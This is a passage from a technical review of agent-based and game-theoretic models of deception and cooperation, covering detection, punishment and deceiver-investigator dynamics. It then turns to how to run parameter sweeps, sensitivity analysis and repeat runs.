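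When deceiving reduced an agent's payoff at all, agents that defected openly largely displaced the deceivers, because they profited from the confusion without that loss. Open defectors also replace deceivers in McNally and Jackson's equations, but only after the deceivers have wiped out the cooperators. In the fake-news simulation, cooperative strategies persisted at a reduced level and recovered between waves of Corruption.

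The noisy balance appears in averages over 30 runs, which can hide waves in individual runs. If deceivers surge at generation 1,000 in one run and at generation 1,400 in another, the mean shows neither surge clearly. Kopp and colleagues plot two individual Corruption runs, and both show repeated waves.

### Did the deceivers cause the damage?

In a population of 50, one deceiver is 2%, so Korb's claim that less than 1% can "catastrophically disrupt" cooperation makes sense only as an average over time or over runs. An average below 1% means fewer than 0.5 deceivers at a time, so at least half of the time there were none. Mutation and selection, not the experimenter, determined this share. Runs that began with deceivers did not differ significantly from runs that began without them.

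To show that these few deceivers did the damage, a modeller needs runs in which agents cannot deceive, because open defectors also arise by mutation in this program and exploit cooperators on their own. The article's main text reports no such runs. The "control cases" for Degradation compare populations that start with deceivers to populations that evolve them, so deception is possible in both. The nearest substitute is the Corruption runs at costs above 0.9, where deceivers could not establish themselves and cooperative and exploitative strategies continued to compete as usual.

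The total share of exploitative agents depended strongly on the cost of deception, even though open defectors never incur that cost. According to Korb, cooperation thrived where the cost was very high. If deceivers had no effect on other agents, raising the cost should not have helped cooperators so much. This is indirect evidence that deception harms cooperation in the model, but it doesn't show how few deceivers are enough.

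A much simpler case shows why the missing comparison matters. In a population of 49 tit-for-tat players and one open defector, everybody is paired at random in each round, and each tit-for-tat player repeats the last move it saw, whoever made it. A player that has met the defector will defect against its next partner, who will defect against the partner after that. Retaliation passes defection on without ending it, and the defector starts a new chain whenever it meets a player that is still cooperating. After about 220 rounds on average, all 49 tit-for-tat players are defecting, although nobody has deceived anyone and no strategy has spread.

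The chains multiply at the same rate whether or not the defector uses Corruption or Degradation. Its partner remembers a defection after the game either way, so deception changes what the defector earns but not how fast cooperation breaks down. The fake-news simulation adds selection, as well as unconditional cooperators and other strategies that can restore cooperation. But its agents also remember moves without remembering who made them. Some of the damage attributed to a few deceivers may therefore come from a few defectors in a population that retaliates against the wrong agents.

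Two further sets of runs could separate these effects. One would use the same settings with deception disabled. The other would replace each deceiver, as it appears, with an open defector, removing the deception while keeping the number of defectors the same. An appendix to the article covers validation experiments. The archived output is public in *IPD Deception Modelling Experimental Data 2017-2018* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018), so other researchers can analyse the existing runs.

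### When deception works less well as it spreads

In all the calculations so far, a disguise works equally well whether deceivers are rare or common. McNally and Jackson show that dropping this assumption can let deceivers and cooperators coexist. In their second model, the disguise's success rate equals one minus the share of deceivers, so the first deceiver is never recognised, but cooperators are almost never fooled once nearly everybody deceives. They suggest that disguises could become less effective as deceivers spread because individuals learn to spot deception by encountering it.

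As before, a cooperator gives up 0.5 to give its partner 1.5, and cooperators mistakenly help 20% of the defectors they have recognised. We assume that a deceiver loses 0.2 per game on its disguise. A lone deceiver among cooperators earns 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, while the cooperators earn 1.0, so deceivers spread. A lone cooperator among deceivers loses 0.1 per game through mistaken help, while the deceivers lose 0.2 on disguises that no longer work, so cooperators spread too. The population settles at about 32% deceivers.

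Lowering the cost of deception to 0.15 raises the balance to about 40% deceivers, and raising the cost to 0.3 lowers it to about 19%. The mixture also has to resist open defectors, which avoid the cost of a disguise but get less help. Here they earn only about 0.2, against about 0.56 for the other two types. If deceivers become too common, however, too few cooperators remain for the benefit of a disguise to exceed its cost, and open defectors can invade and end cooperation.

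The same assumption reverses the example model's behaviour. If the detection rate q equals the deceiver share d and k stays at 0.2, deceivers can always invade, because honest agents hardly ever recognise the first few. They stop spreading at a share of about 53%, and the population moves towards that share from either side. With a constant detection rate of 0.6, the population moved away from a share of 75% in either direction.

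When cooperators coexist with deceivers, there is less cooperation and cooperators earn less than they would in an honest population. At 53% deceivers, only about a third of all moves in the example model are cooperative, and both types earn about 1.7 per game instead of the 3 that an honest population earns. In McNally and Jackson's mixture, cooperators earn 0.56 instead of 1.0. Experiments with people suggest a similar pattern. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* (Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues, 2018) cites recent experiments in which participants could fake their reputations and cooperation continued, to the detriment of the honest participants they deceived. A study that recorded only the level of cooperation would miss that loss.

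The stabilising effect also requires detection to improve as deception spreads, and some models include nothing that would make it improve. In the gossip simulations by Számadó and colleagues, where selection never favours honest reporting, cooperation collapsed whatever the costs and benefits of helping. The speed at which detection improves also matters. McNally and Jackson's cooperators adjust instantly to the current number of deceivers, but Sobkowicz's agents had to evolve better detection, and in one run defectors took over before they did.

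## Can detecting and punishing deceivers restore cooperation?

Honest agents in the example model recognise deceivers without losing any payoff. Real checking takes effort, and an agent that checks earns less than an honest agent that leaves the checking to others. Sarkadi and colleagues included this problem in a simulation where some agents give up part of their payoff to investigate and punish deceivers.

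### A shared pot and its police

The agents play a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. The program draws five of 100 agents, and each can put 1 unit into a shared pot. The program triples the pot and divides it equally among the five. If everyone contributes, each agent gets 3 back and is 2 units better off. If one agent keeps its unit, the tripled pot is 12 and everyone gets 2.4, so the free-rider gains 2.4 and each contributor gains 1.4. The simulation's payoff formulas are slightly harsher because an agent gets nothing back from its own contribution, so free-riding leaves it a full unit better off than contributing.

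Sarkadi and colleagues think of the pot as shared knowledge. An open defector adds nothing to it, and a deceiver adds false information while passing for a contributor. "Loners" stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 0.3. Several kinds of agent contribute and also police the others:

- Peer punishers fine each open defector 0.7 and lose 0.7 for every fine they impose.
- Pool punishers pay 0.7 into a punishment fund before every game, whether or not anyone needs punishing.
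- Interrogators ignore open defectors. They question cooperators and deceivers, at 0.5 per agent questioned, and pay a further 0.5 for each deceiver they catch.
- Hybrids combine interrogation with either peer or pool punishment.

Ordinary cooperators pay a tax of 0.5, which the program shares out among the police.

Two expenses reduce a deceiver's payoff. The cognitive load is the effort of keeping up a story, and leakage is the evidence that a liar lets slip:

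cognitive load = agents to convince × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)

leakage = interrogators × (1 − skill) × 0.8

Trust is the share of the population that does not openly defect, skill is the deceiver's ability to communicate (0.5 in the main runs), and 0.8 is the penalty for a deceiver that gets caught. The program multiplies the sum by 4/99 because an agent meets only four of the other 99 in a game. It scales the fines, the tax and the interrogators' expenses the same way.

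In a population of 60 cooperators, 10 interrogators, 10 deceivers and 20 open defectors, a deceiver has 80 agents to convince. With trust at 0.8, its cognitive load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8 and its leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4. Their total, 12, scales down to about 0.48, less than half of the unit that the deceiver saves by not contributing. For deceiving to have a lower payoff than cooperating, the number of interrogators would have to rise from 10 to about 43, with each new one replacing a cooperator.

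Because the trust measure counts deceivers as trustworthy, only open defectors make lying harder, and a population full of deceivers is as easy to fool as an honest one. In McNally and Jackson's second model, by contrast, disguises fail more often as deceivers spread, which lets cooperators survive.

### Six populations

Sarkadi and colleagues compared six sets of strategies, running 1,000 simulations for each set at each of two imitation strengths. Every simulation began with 100 open defectors and ran for 100,000 games. When the imitation strength *s* is high, agents rarely copy a strategy that earns less than their own. The two strengths were infinity, at which agents never copy such a strategy, and 1,000, which the paper calls weak or intermediate. If the copying rule has the usual Fermi form, *s* is 1/K, so Szolnoki and Perc's K of 0.1 corresponds to a strength of only 10.

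The table gives average shares. Loners make up the rest.

| Strategies besides cooperators, defectors and loners | Cooperative, s = 1,000 | Free-riding, s = 1,000 | Cooperative, s infinite | Free-riding, s infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peer and pool punishers | over 99% | 0% | over 99% | 0% |
| peer and pool punishers, deceivers | 19% | 62% | 20% | 62% |
| pool punishers, interrogators, deceivers | 19% | 59% | 19% | 59% |
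| peer punishers, interrogators, deceivers | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| pool hybrids, deceivers | 14% | 60% | 13% | 60% |
| peer hybrids, deceivers | 28% | 49% | 77% | 16% |

Without deceivers, peer punishers alone made up 99.8% of the population at the finite strength, even though the population started with no contributors. Punishers dominate because they out-earn the cooperators that might otherwise replace them. A peer punisher loses nothing when there is nobody to punish, while a cooperator always pays the tax.

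Deceivers break this arrangement because peer punishers can't detect them. Among 99 peer punishers, a lone open defector earns about 0.17 after fines, while a lone deceiver earns 2.97, one unit more than the punishers around it. The deceiver also has no cognitive load, since nobody openly defects and trust is complete. After deceivers displace the punishers, open defectors can return, and they lose no payoff to disguising themselves. In the simulations, open defectors ended up at 32%, deceivers at 30% and peer punishers at 13%.

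Adding specialised interrogators barely helped. When interrogators replaced the peer punishers, the share of deceivers fell from 30% to 22%, but the share of open defectors rose from 32% to 38%. Interrogators made up only 3% of that population, and 5% when peer punishers were also present.

### Why the hybrids needed perfect imitation

Peer hybrids can deal with both kinds of free-rider. At a skill of 0.5, a lone deceiver among 99 hybrids earns about 1.37, compared with 1.94 for the hybrids. Yet at an imitation strength of 1,000, hybrids made up only 18% of the population, and free-riders still outnumbered all cooperative agents combined. At infinite imitation strength, the hybrids' share reached 74%.

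The published formulas suggest that the threat to peer hybrids comes from ordinary cooperators, which contribute to the pot but don't police others. With one cooperator among 99 hybrids, the cooperator pays a tax of 0.5 and each hybrid spends 0.5 questioning it. The hybrids also share the tax, which leaves them ahead by only 0.0002 per game after scaling. With two cooperators, each hybrid has two agents to question, and the cooperators are ahead by 0.02.

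At infinite selection strength, a payoff difference of 0.0002 is enough to make a lone cooperator always copy the hybrids, and a second cooperator rarely appears in time. At a strength of 1,000, the Fermi rule treats such a small difference almost as a tie, and the cooperator wins about 45% of the comparisons that lead to a change of strategy. Once there are two or more cooperators, they have the advantage and replace the police, which leaves nobody to stop deceivers and open defectors.

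The 77% therefore depends on how the tax compares with the price of questioning an agent. Both are 0.5. If the tax were even slightly lower, below 0.495, a lone cooperator would earn more than the hybrids, and perfect imitation would work against the hybrids. Sarkadi and colleagues found that a higher tax favours peer hybrids, which fits this account. They also found that a higher tax promotes deception in the population without interrogators, where it makes cooperators pay more for police who can't catch deceivers.

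Even at infinite strength, the hybrids' share had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across runs, so populations varied widely around the average. The reported p-values below 0.01 are little help in judging this variation, because with 1,000 runs almost any difference can be statistically significant.

### Does the model favour decentralised policing?

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that societies should avoid central regulation of public knowledge and let members investigate and punish one another. One of their examples is Silk Road, an online drug market where users checked sellers' claims in public forums. The model supports this recommendation less than readers might infer from the 77% figure.

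Only the runs with infinite imitation strength restored cooperation. The paper's hypothesis that peer hybrids would do so at a strength of 1,000 failed. With perfect imitation, an agent always recognises which of two strategies earns more, however small the difference, and never copies the worse one. People learning from each other are unlikely to be that accurate.

For cooperation to recover, deceivers also have to be fairly unskilled communicators. When Sarkadi and colleagues raised communicative skill to its maximum, deception won even against peer hybrids. This follows from the formulas, which multiply both parts of the deceiver's cost by (1 − skill), so the cost is zero at maximum skill. Even below the maximum, a lone deceiver among 99 peer hybrids earns more than they do once its skill exceeds about 0.68, because it loses 3.2 × (1 − skill) to leakage. The main runs assume a skill of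 0.5, and the paper gives no measurement to support that value.

The comparison between central and decentralised policing has a further weakness. Both types of hybrid interrogate agents individually, but they pay differently for punishing open defectors. Pool hybrids pay a standing fee of 0.7, while peer hybrids pay for each offender they punish. In a well-behaved population, pool hybrids still pay the fee, so cooperators that contribute the same amount to the pot end up about 0.7 ahead and easily replace them. Sarkadi and colleagues could make pool hybrids viable only by raising the penalty for deception above 800, a thousand times its normal value.

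In the model, agents choose to become police and bear the cost themselves. A real central authority might spread the cost over everyone or investigate more cheaply than individuals can, but the model allows for neither. The results are therefore stronger evidence that voluntary police lose out to honest agents who don't share the work than that central policing is a mistake.

### When better detection backfires

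On Szolnoki and Perc's grid, deceivers sometimes did better when disguising themselves reduced their payoff more, and cooperators sometimes gained nothing from recognising open defectors more often. A few lines of algebra explain both effects.

In Szolnoki and Perc's game, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. An agent that exploits a cooperator earns 1 + r and its victim loses r, where r is the strength of the dilemma. Cooperators recognise an open defector with probability p, and a deceiver loses k per game in exchange for a disguise that always works.

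The disguise makes a difference only when a deceiver meets a cooperator that would have recognised an open defector. It then brings in an extra 1 + r. If c is the share of cooperators, the average gain is p(1 + r)c. Deceivers and open defectors earn the same when this gain equals k, so

c = k / [p(1 + r)].

A more expensive disguise requires *more* cooperators to make it worthwhile, and better detection of open defectors means that fewer are needed. Requiring cooperators to earn the same as the other two types fixes the remaining shares. For r = 0.3 they are:

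| Detection of open defectors (p) | Cost of disguise (k) | Cooperators | Deceivers | Open defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 33% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 19% | 39% | 42% |

Doubling the cost of deception doubles the deceivers' share. Raising detection from 80% to 100% lowers the cooperators' share, because deceivers gain the share that open defectors lose.

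These balance points are for a well-mixed population, which does not stay at them because small deviations grow into widening cycles. On the grid, all three types can coexist stably. At a cost of 0.2, improving detection on the grid turned open defectors into deceivers and left the share of cooperators almost unchanged. Szolnoki and Perc write that only the spatial patterns can explain why costlier deception does better. The algebra suggests that the grid is needed for all three types to persist, but that the payoffs determine the direction of the effect.

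In a stronger dilemma (r = 0.7) without deceivers, open defectors took over the grid when detection was below about 52%, and cooperators took over when it was above. After Szolnoki and Perc added deceivers, cooperators still eliminated everyone else over an intermediate range of detection rates, but, oddly, deceivers survived at higher rates. At a disguise cost of 0.6, the deceivers' share grew gradually as detection improved, whereas at a cost of 0.05 they appeared abruptly and the population fluctuated widely. These fluctuations persisted on larger grids, so they were not an effect of small population size.

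Szolnoki and Perc's paradox concerns the detection of open defectors. They note that if cooperators could also unmask deceivers, the payoff that deceivers lose by disguising themselves would simply be a disadvantage. The paradox is a reason to be wary of policing only visible offenders, as the peer punishers did when Sarkadi and colleagues exposed them to deceivers. It gives no reason to expect that catching more deceivers would backfire.

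### Investigators that never give up

If voluntary investigators keep losing out to honest agents who don't investigate, a designer could add investigators that never change strategy. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) tests this with 900 agents. The added investigators represent AI systems placed in a human population, although in the simulation they are just agents with a fixed strategy.

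The agents play Deceiver's Game X, which comes from Sarkadi and Lewis (2024), in *The Triangles of Dishonesty*. It has three strategies: deceivers, truth-tellers, and investigators, which tell the truth and also check what others tell them. At the settings used for the main results, successful deception is worth 0.5, deceiving costs 0.4 and investigating costs 0.25. One agent's gain is always the other's loss:

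| Meeting | Winner | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| deceiver and truth-teller | deceiver | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 |
| truth-teller and investigator | truth-teller | 0.25 |
| investigator and deceiver | investigator | 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 |

When the deception cost is between 0.25 and 0.5, deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and populations rotate among the three strategies. Below 0.25, deceivers would beat both rivals, and above 0.5 they would lose to both. Song and colleagues saw the rotation on all three of their networks, which were a square grid, a scale-free network (where a few agents have very many links) and a fully connected population. In the fully connected population, all strategies earn the same when 50% of agents are deceivers, 30% are truth-tellers and 20% are investigators.

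Song and colleagues then fixed some randomly chosen agents as truth-tellers or investigators. The others could copy them but not change them. Each result is an average over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, measured over the last 5,000 steps. The table shows the density of fixed agents at which each effect was strongest.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Fixed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
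|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |
| Fully connected | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |

Fixed truth-tellers made deception more common, while fixed investigators made truth-telling more common. The paper attributes the first effect to the supply of honest victims, but that is only part of the explanation. A deceiver gains 0.10 from meeting a truth-teller, and an investigator loses 0.25 by checking one needlessly. Truth-tellers therefore help deceivers mostly by driving out the investigators.

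Song and colleagues also conclude that adding more fixed agents can weaken the effect, so their number should be "calibrated rather than maximized". For the fully connected population, this conclusion seems to come from how the outcomes are counted. If a share z of the population are fixed investigators and nobody else investigates, a truth-teller does 0.40 better than a deceiver against each investigator and 0.10 worse against everybody else. Truth-telling therefore does better overall when 0.40z exceeds 0.10(1 − z), or when z is above 20%. Above that threshold, every agent that can still choose should tell the truth, and adding investigators should do no harm.

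The reported peak is at exactly 20% fixed investigators, with 80% truth-tellers, which adds up to the whole population. The same calculation for fixed truth-tellers gives a threshold of 30%, and the reported peak has 30% truth-tellers and 70% deceivers. The paper describes its figures as shares of the agents that are free to change, but these sums suggest that they are shares of all agents. If so, truth-telling declines past the peak only because fixed investigators replace adaptable truth-tellers, and the number of deceivers does not rise.

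The grid is close to the same ceiling, with sums of 98% and 95%. On the scale-free network, the effect peaked at a very low density, fell, and rose again to a weaker peak at around 30%. The ceiling can't explain that dip. The dip may be related to the best-connected agents, which have the largest total payoffs because the program adds up payoffs over all of an agent's links. A designer would want to know what happens when the fixed investigators are deliberately placed in these positions, but the study leaves that for later work.

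An "exposure penalty" for deceivers caught by investigators also failed to promote truth-telling, probably because of its formula. The penalty ε changes a deceiver's payoff against an investigator from −0.15 to −0.15 × (1 − ε), so a larger penalty *reduces* the deceiver's loss. At ε = 0.8, the balance in a fully connected population shifts to 66% deceivers, 8% truth-tellers and 26% investigators. Song and colleagues observed a shift in this direction, but this is not evidence that penalties for exposed liars are useless.

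The results still support two conclusions, that unpaid checking is unstable and that a committed minority can stabilise it. Both hold under favourable assumptions, because the investigators are always right and so never accuse an honest agent. The payoffs, however, make the task harder. They measure advantage over the partner, so a truth-teller "gains" 0.25 merely because an investigator has spent 0.25. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the earlier work, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception was evolutionarily stable only when agents tried to outdo others, not when they cared only about their own payoffs.

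### An arms race in reading minds

These models hold skill and reliability constant, but a population of investigators gives deceivers a reason to improve. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what another agent believes and will do. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), by Nitay Alon and colleagues, describes it as key to deception, since a liar has to know which actions will create a false belief. This reasoning can be recursive. A seller may consider what a buyer believes about a car, and a more sophisticated seller also considers what the buyer thinks the seller is trying to hide. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of such steps it takes.

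In Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), deceivers and investigators with different depths of theory of mind compete in the Evolutionary Deception Game. Investigators must reason one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. The strategies again form a cycle, because deeper investigators pressure deceivers to reason more deeply too. Greater depth affects deceivers differently from investigators, and the outcome also depends on population size and how strongly agents imitate success.

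This makes the skill setting in the 2021 model look more doubtful. Peer hybrids can hold off deceivers whose skill is 0.5, but selection would favour any deceiver whose skill exceeded 0.68. If interrogators could improve too, the outcome would depend on which side improved faster and what each gave up to improve. The 2021 simulations can't test this because every deceiver in a run has the same fixed skill.

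Investigators may not always need to reason more deeply than deceivers. Alon and colleagues use anomaly detection, which looks for behaviour that an agent wouldn't expect from an honest partner. Song and colleagues report that this can limit the damage done by opponents who reason more deeply than their victims, but only if agents care about their own payoffs. They think a deceiver that will accept a loss to make its victim lose more is probably impossible to deter. Fines and interrogations in all these models work by making deception unprofitable, which matters less to an agent that measures success by the harm to its rival.

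## What can a parameter sweep show, and how should it be run?

A parameter sweep runs a model over many combinations of its settings to find where each outcome occurs. In the model by Sarkadi and colleagues, peer hybrids restored cooperation at infinite imitation strength but not at a strength of 1,000. A team that ran only one of those settings would have missed that the result depends on imitation strength.

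A reader can sweep the example model by hand, because the tipping point derived earlier has a formula, d* = (4q − 2 + k)/(3q − 1). The table gives d* for five detection rates and five costs of deception. If d* is 0, deceivers spread however few they are, and if it is 1, honest agents win however many deceivers there are.

| Detection rate (q) | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.3 | k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
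| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most models have no such formula, so each cell of the table would take a batch of runs, and the modeller has to decide which cells to fill.

### One parameter at a time

The design that takes the least computation varies one parameter at a time through its range, holding the others at their baseline values. Six parameters with five values each need only 25 settings, the baseline plus four alternatives per parameter. The results are easy to plot, and a sudden jump in a curve shows a tipping point for that parameter when the others are at baseline.

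Varying one parameter at a time fails when the effect of one parameter depends on another. From a baseline of q = 0.4 and k = 0, raising only the cost k to 0.4 leaves d* at 0, as does raising only the detection rate q to 0.5. A modeller would conclude that neither change protects honest agents, but making both raises d* to 0.80.

How important a parameter looks also depends on the baseline. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.4 leaves the tipping point unchanged at q = 0.4, but raises it by 0.80 at q = 0.5 and by 0.14 at q = 0.8. Teams using the same model with different baselines could therefore publish different conclusions about how much the cost of deception matters.

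More parameters make this worse. If the ranges form a cube with the baseline at its centre, every setting the design can reach lies inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills 8% of the cube with six parameters and 0.25% with ten. The design does not explore the corners, where several parameters take extreme values at once.

### Grids and Latin hypercubes

A full grid runs every combination of parameter values, as the table does, so it detects every interaction that its spacing can resolve. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Six parameters at five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 settings, and 30 repeat runs of each setting make 468,750 runs. At one second per run, one processor would take about five and a half days. A seventh parameter, also at five values, would raise that to about 27 days.

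The grid tests only five values of each parameter. At k = 0.2, the value in the table jumps from 0 to 0.40 between detection rates of 0.4 and 0.5, but the table doesn't show that deceivers can no longer persist at exactly 0.45. A modeller can run a coarse grid first, then add finer steps where neighbouring cells differ.

Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into n equal slices and draws n settings so that every slice of every parameter occurs exactly once. With the five values in the table, one such draw of (q, k) is (0.4, 0.2), (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1), which covers all five values of both parameters in five settings. A sample of 500 settings would try 500 values of each of six parameters. At 30 runs per setting, it would need 15,000 runs, about 3% of what the full grid needs.

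A draw can also turn out badly. The settings (0.4, 0), (0.5, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.4) obey the same rule, but q and k rise together, so nobody could separate their effects. Programs usually generate many draws and keep one whose points lie far apart, though even a good draw can miss a narrow region.

### Dividing up the variance

A sweep over six parameters produces more numbers than anyone can take in from a table. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, condense them into the proportion of the output's variance that each parameter accounts for. If Y is the output and Xᵢ one of the parameters, the first-order index is

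Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To find the numerator, the modeller holds Xᵢ at one value, averages the output over all the other parameters, repeats this for every value of Xᵢ and takes the variance of those averages. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that the index is the expected reduction in the output's variance if Xᵢ were fixed, which makes it useful for deciding which parameter to measure first.

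The total index adds every interaction in which the parameter takes part:

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

Here the modeller fixes the other parameters, measures how much the output still varies with Xᵢ, and averages that over all the other parameters' settings. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the two indices are equal only if the effect of Xᵢ doesn't depend on the values of the other parameters. Both formulas assume that the parameters vary independently.

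The four table entries for which the one-at-a-time design failed can serve as a worked example. Here q is 0.4 or 0.5 and k is 0 or 0.4, and d* is 0.80 when both are at their higher value and 0 otherwise. The four values have a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.12. The average d* is 0 at q = 0.4 and 0.40 at q = 0.5. The variance of these two averages is 0.04, so the first-order index of q is 0.04/0.12, or one third. By symmetry, the first-order index of k is also one third, and the remaining third is due to their interaction. The variance over q is 0 when k = 0 and 0.16 when k = 0.4, which averages 0.08, so the total index of q is 0.08/0.12, or two thirds.

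Over all 25 cells, the first-order index is 83% for the detection rate and 10% for the cost, and their interaction accounts for the other 7%. The indices have changed even though the model is the same, because a Sobol index depends on both the model and the parameter ranges. A claim such as "detection matters eight times as much as cost" therefore means little without the ranges.

For larger models, the usual way to estimate the indices is a sampling scheme by Andrea Saltelli, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models. The program draws two random lists, A and B, each with N settings. For each parameter, it makes a copy of A in which that parameter's values come from B. Each setting in the copy differs from its counterpart in A only in that parameter, so the squared differences between their outputs give the total index. It shares only that parameter with its counterpart in B, so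 the correlation between those outputs gives the first-order index. The scheme needs N × (number of parameters + 2) settings. With N = 1,000 and six parameters, that is 8,000 settings, or 240,000 runs at 30 runs per setting.

Without repeat runs at each setting, random variation distorts the sensitivity indices. Suppose that random seeds account for 20% of the output's variance and that one parameter has no effect. Two runs that differ only in that parameter and their seeds will still produce different outputs, so the parameter receives a total index of 0.20 instead of zero. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports a similar error in eFAST, another method for estimating the indices, which attributed random variation to the parameters' total effects. Averaging several runs per setting reduces this error.

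The same review describes long run times as a major obstacle to global sensitivity analysis of agent-based models, and surrogates as a promising way around it. A surrogate is a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of real runs, and it can estimate results for thousands of further settings with little extra computation. However, a smooth surrogate can make an abrupt change in the outcome look gradual, which is a serious defect in a study of tipping points.

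*Detecting Tipping points in Ecological Models with Sensitivity Analysis* warns that ignoring tipping points can produce misleading statistics about a model's behaviour, and sensitivity indices are no exception. Suppose that every run of the example model starts with 30% deceivers and the output is whether cooperation survives. Leaving chance aside, it survives wherever the table shows more than 0.30. The cost of deception then makes no difference at four of the five detection rates, but at q = 0.5 it alone determines whether cooperation survives. Its first-order index is only 5%, and a modeller who dropped the parameter for that reason would miss its effect at q = 0.5. Its total index of 24% is a better sign that the parameter matters, but only the map shows at which detection rate it does.

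The indices also change during a run, so *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation* (2026) defines them both at a single time point and over a series of time points. In the example model, the cost of deception has no effect on the proportion of cooperative moves until agents begin to imitate one another, so its index is zero until then and can grow only afterwards.

### The payoff table as a parameter

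All the values of d* above are for a successful deceiver who earns T = 5, the conventional payoff, which Kopp and colleagues also kept fixed.

Changing T from 5 to 4 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma with the same ranking of payoffs. A lone deceiver among honest agents earns T when its disguise works and 1 when it fails, while the honest agents earn 3. If deception has no cost, the honest agents are ahead when

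q > (T − 3) / (T − 1).

To keep out the first deceivers, cooperators must recognise a third of all deceptions at T = 4, more than half at T = 5 and 78% at T = 10.

The whole map shifts with this threshold. For T = 4 the tipping point becomes (3q − 1 + k)/(2q), and the row for q = 0.4 changes from all zeros to 0.25, 0.38, 0.50, 0.63 and 0.75. A modeller who kept the payoff table fixed, however finely they varied q and k, would report that a detection rate of 40% does not work at any cost up to 0.4, when that result depends on an arbitrary value of T.

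In the example model, the modeller can fix two of the four payoffs, say P = 1 and R = 3, and sweep only T and S. Agents compare averages over ten games, so adding a constant to all four payoffs changes nothing, and neither does multiplying the payoffs and k by the same positive number.

### How many repeat runs

*Enhancing Computational Efficiency in NetLogo* (2026) recommends using each run's number in the sweep as its random seed. Repeat runs then have different seeds, so they aren't copies of one another, and each seed is known, so others can reproduce the run.

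*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier simulations with language-model agents for relying on single runs, and uses 30 runs with different seeds for its own simulated technology forum. Whether 30 is enough depends on how the outcomes are distributed.

A few runs are enough far from a tipping point, because nearly all of them end the same way. Near the tipping point, some populations in the example model become fully honest and others fully deceptive. If half the runs end at each extreme, mean cooperation is 50%, and a reader who sees only the mean will imagine a mixed society even though no population settled at that level. Showing a histogram of final outcomes, or stating that 15 of 30 runs collapsed, prevents this mistake.

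The uncertainty is also greatest there. If a proportion p of n runs collapse, the standard error of that proportion is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If half of all runs collapse, an estimate of that share from 30 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 18 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 1,070 runs. If only a tenth of runs collapse, about 385 runs give the same 3-point margin.

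Results also need cautious interpretation when every run ends the same way. If one run in a hundred collapses, a set of 30 runs has a 74% chance of containing no collapse. If all 30 survive, the upper 95% confidence limit on the collapse rate is still nearly 10%. With only three runs per setting, as in Hartvigsen's study, all three can end the same way and the limit on the rate of the opposite outcome is still 63%.

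Running every setting the same number of times is therefore a poor use of computer time. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) sampled 200 settings and found that four runs per setting brought the standard error of the mean below 2% on average. But the noise was uneven, and the paper warns that complex systems often have highly localised instabilities, which a calculation that assumes uniform noise misses. The average standard error can be low even when the estimates at the few settings next to a boundary are very imprecise.

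A modeller can instead run every setting ten times, then give the full 1,070 runs only to settings where the outcomes differ. If a twentieth of the settings qualify, this takes about a million runs, compared with 16.7 million for running all 15,625 settings in the grid 1,070 times each. It will miss some settings where collapse is rare, since ten runs at a collapse rate of 5% all end without collapse 60% of the time.

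Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose a stopping rule to replace choosing a round number of runs, such as 30 or 1,000. After at least 30 runs, the program divides the variance of each outcome by its mean and multiplies by 100. It then adds runs one at a time and stops when this figure has changed by less than a threshold, Ω, for a set number of consecutive runs. The modeller states Ω in advance and reports how many runs were needed.

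The rule lets readers see how the number of runs was chosen, but it doesn't guarantee precision, because each new run moves a running estimate less than the last one did, however far the estimate is from the truth. Suppose that half of all runs collapse, the program scores each run 0 or 1, and Ω is 1. One more run changes the figure by roughly 50/n, so the changes drop below Ω after about 50 runs, when the margin of error on the collapse rate is still 14 points. The figure also depends on the unit of measurement. Scoring the same runs 0 or 100 multiplies it by 100, and the rule then requires about 5,000 runs. The universal Ω that Lofgren and colleagues hope for would need a ratio without units. For a collapse rate, the modeller can choose a margin of error and calculate n from the formula above.

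### Why p-values mean little here

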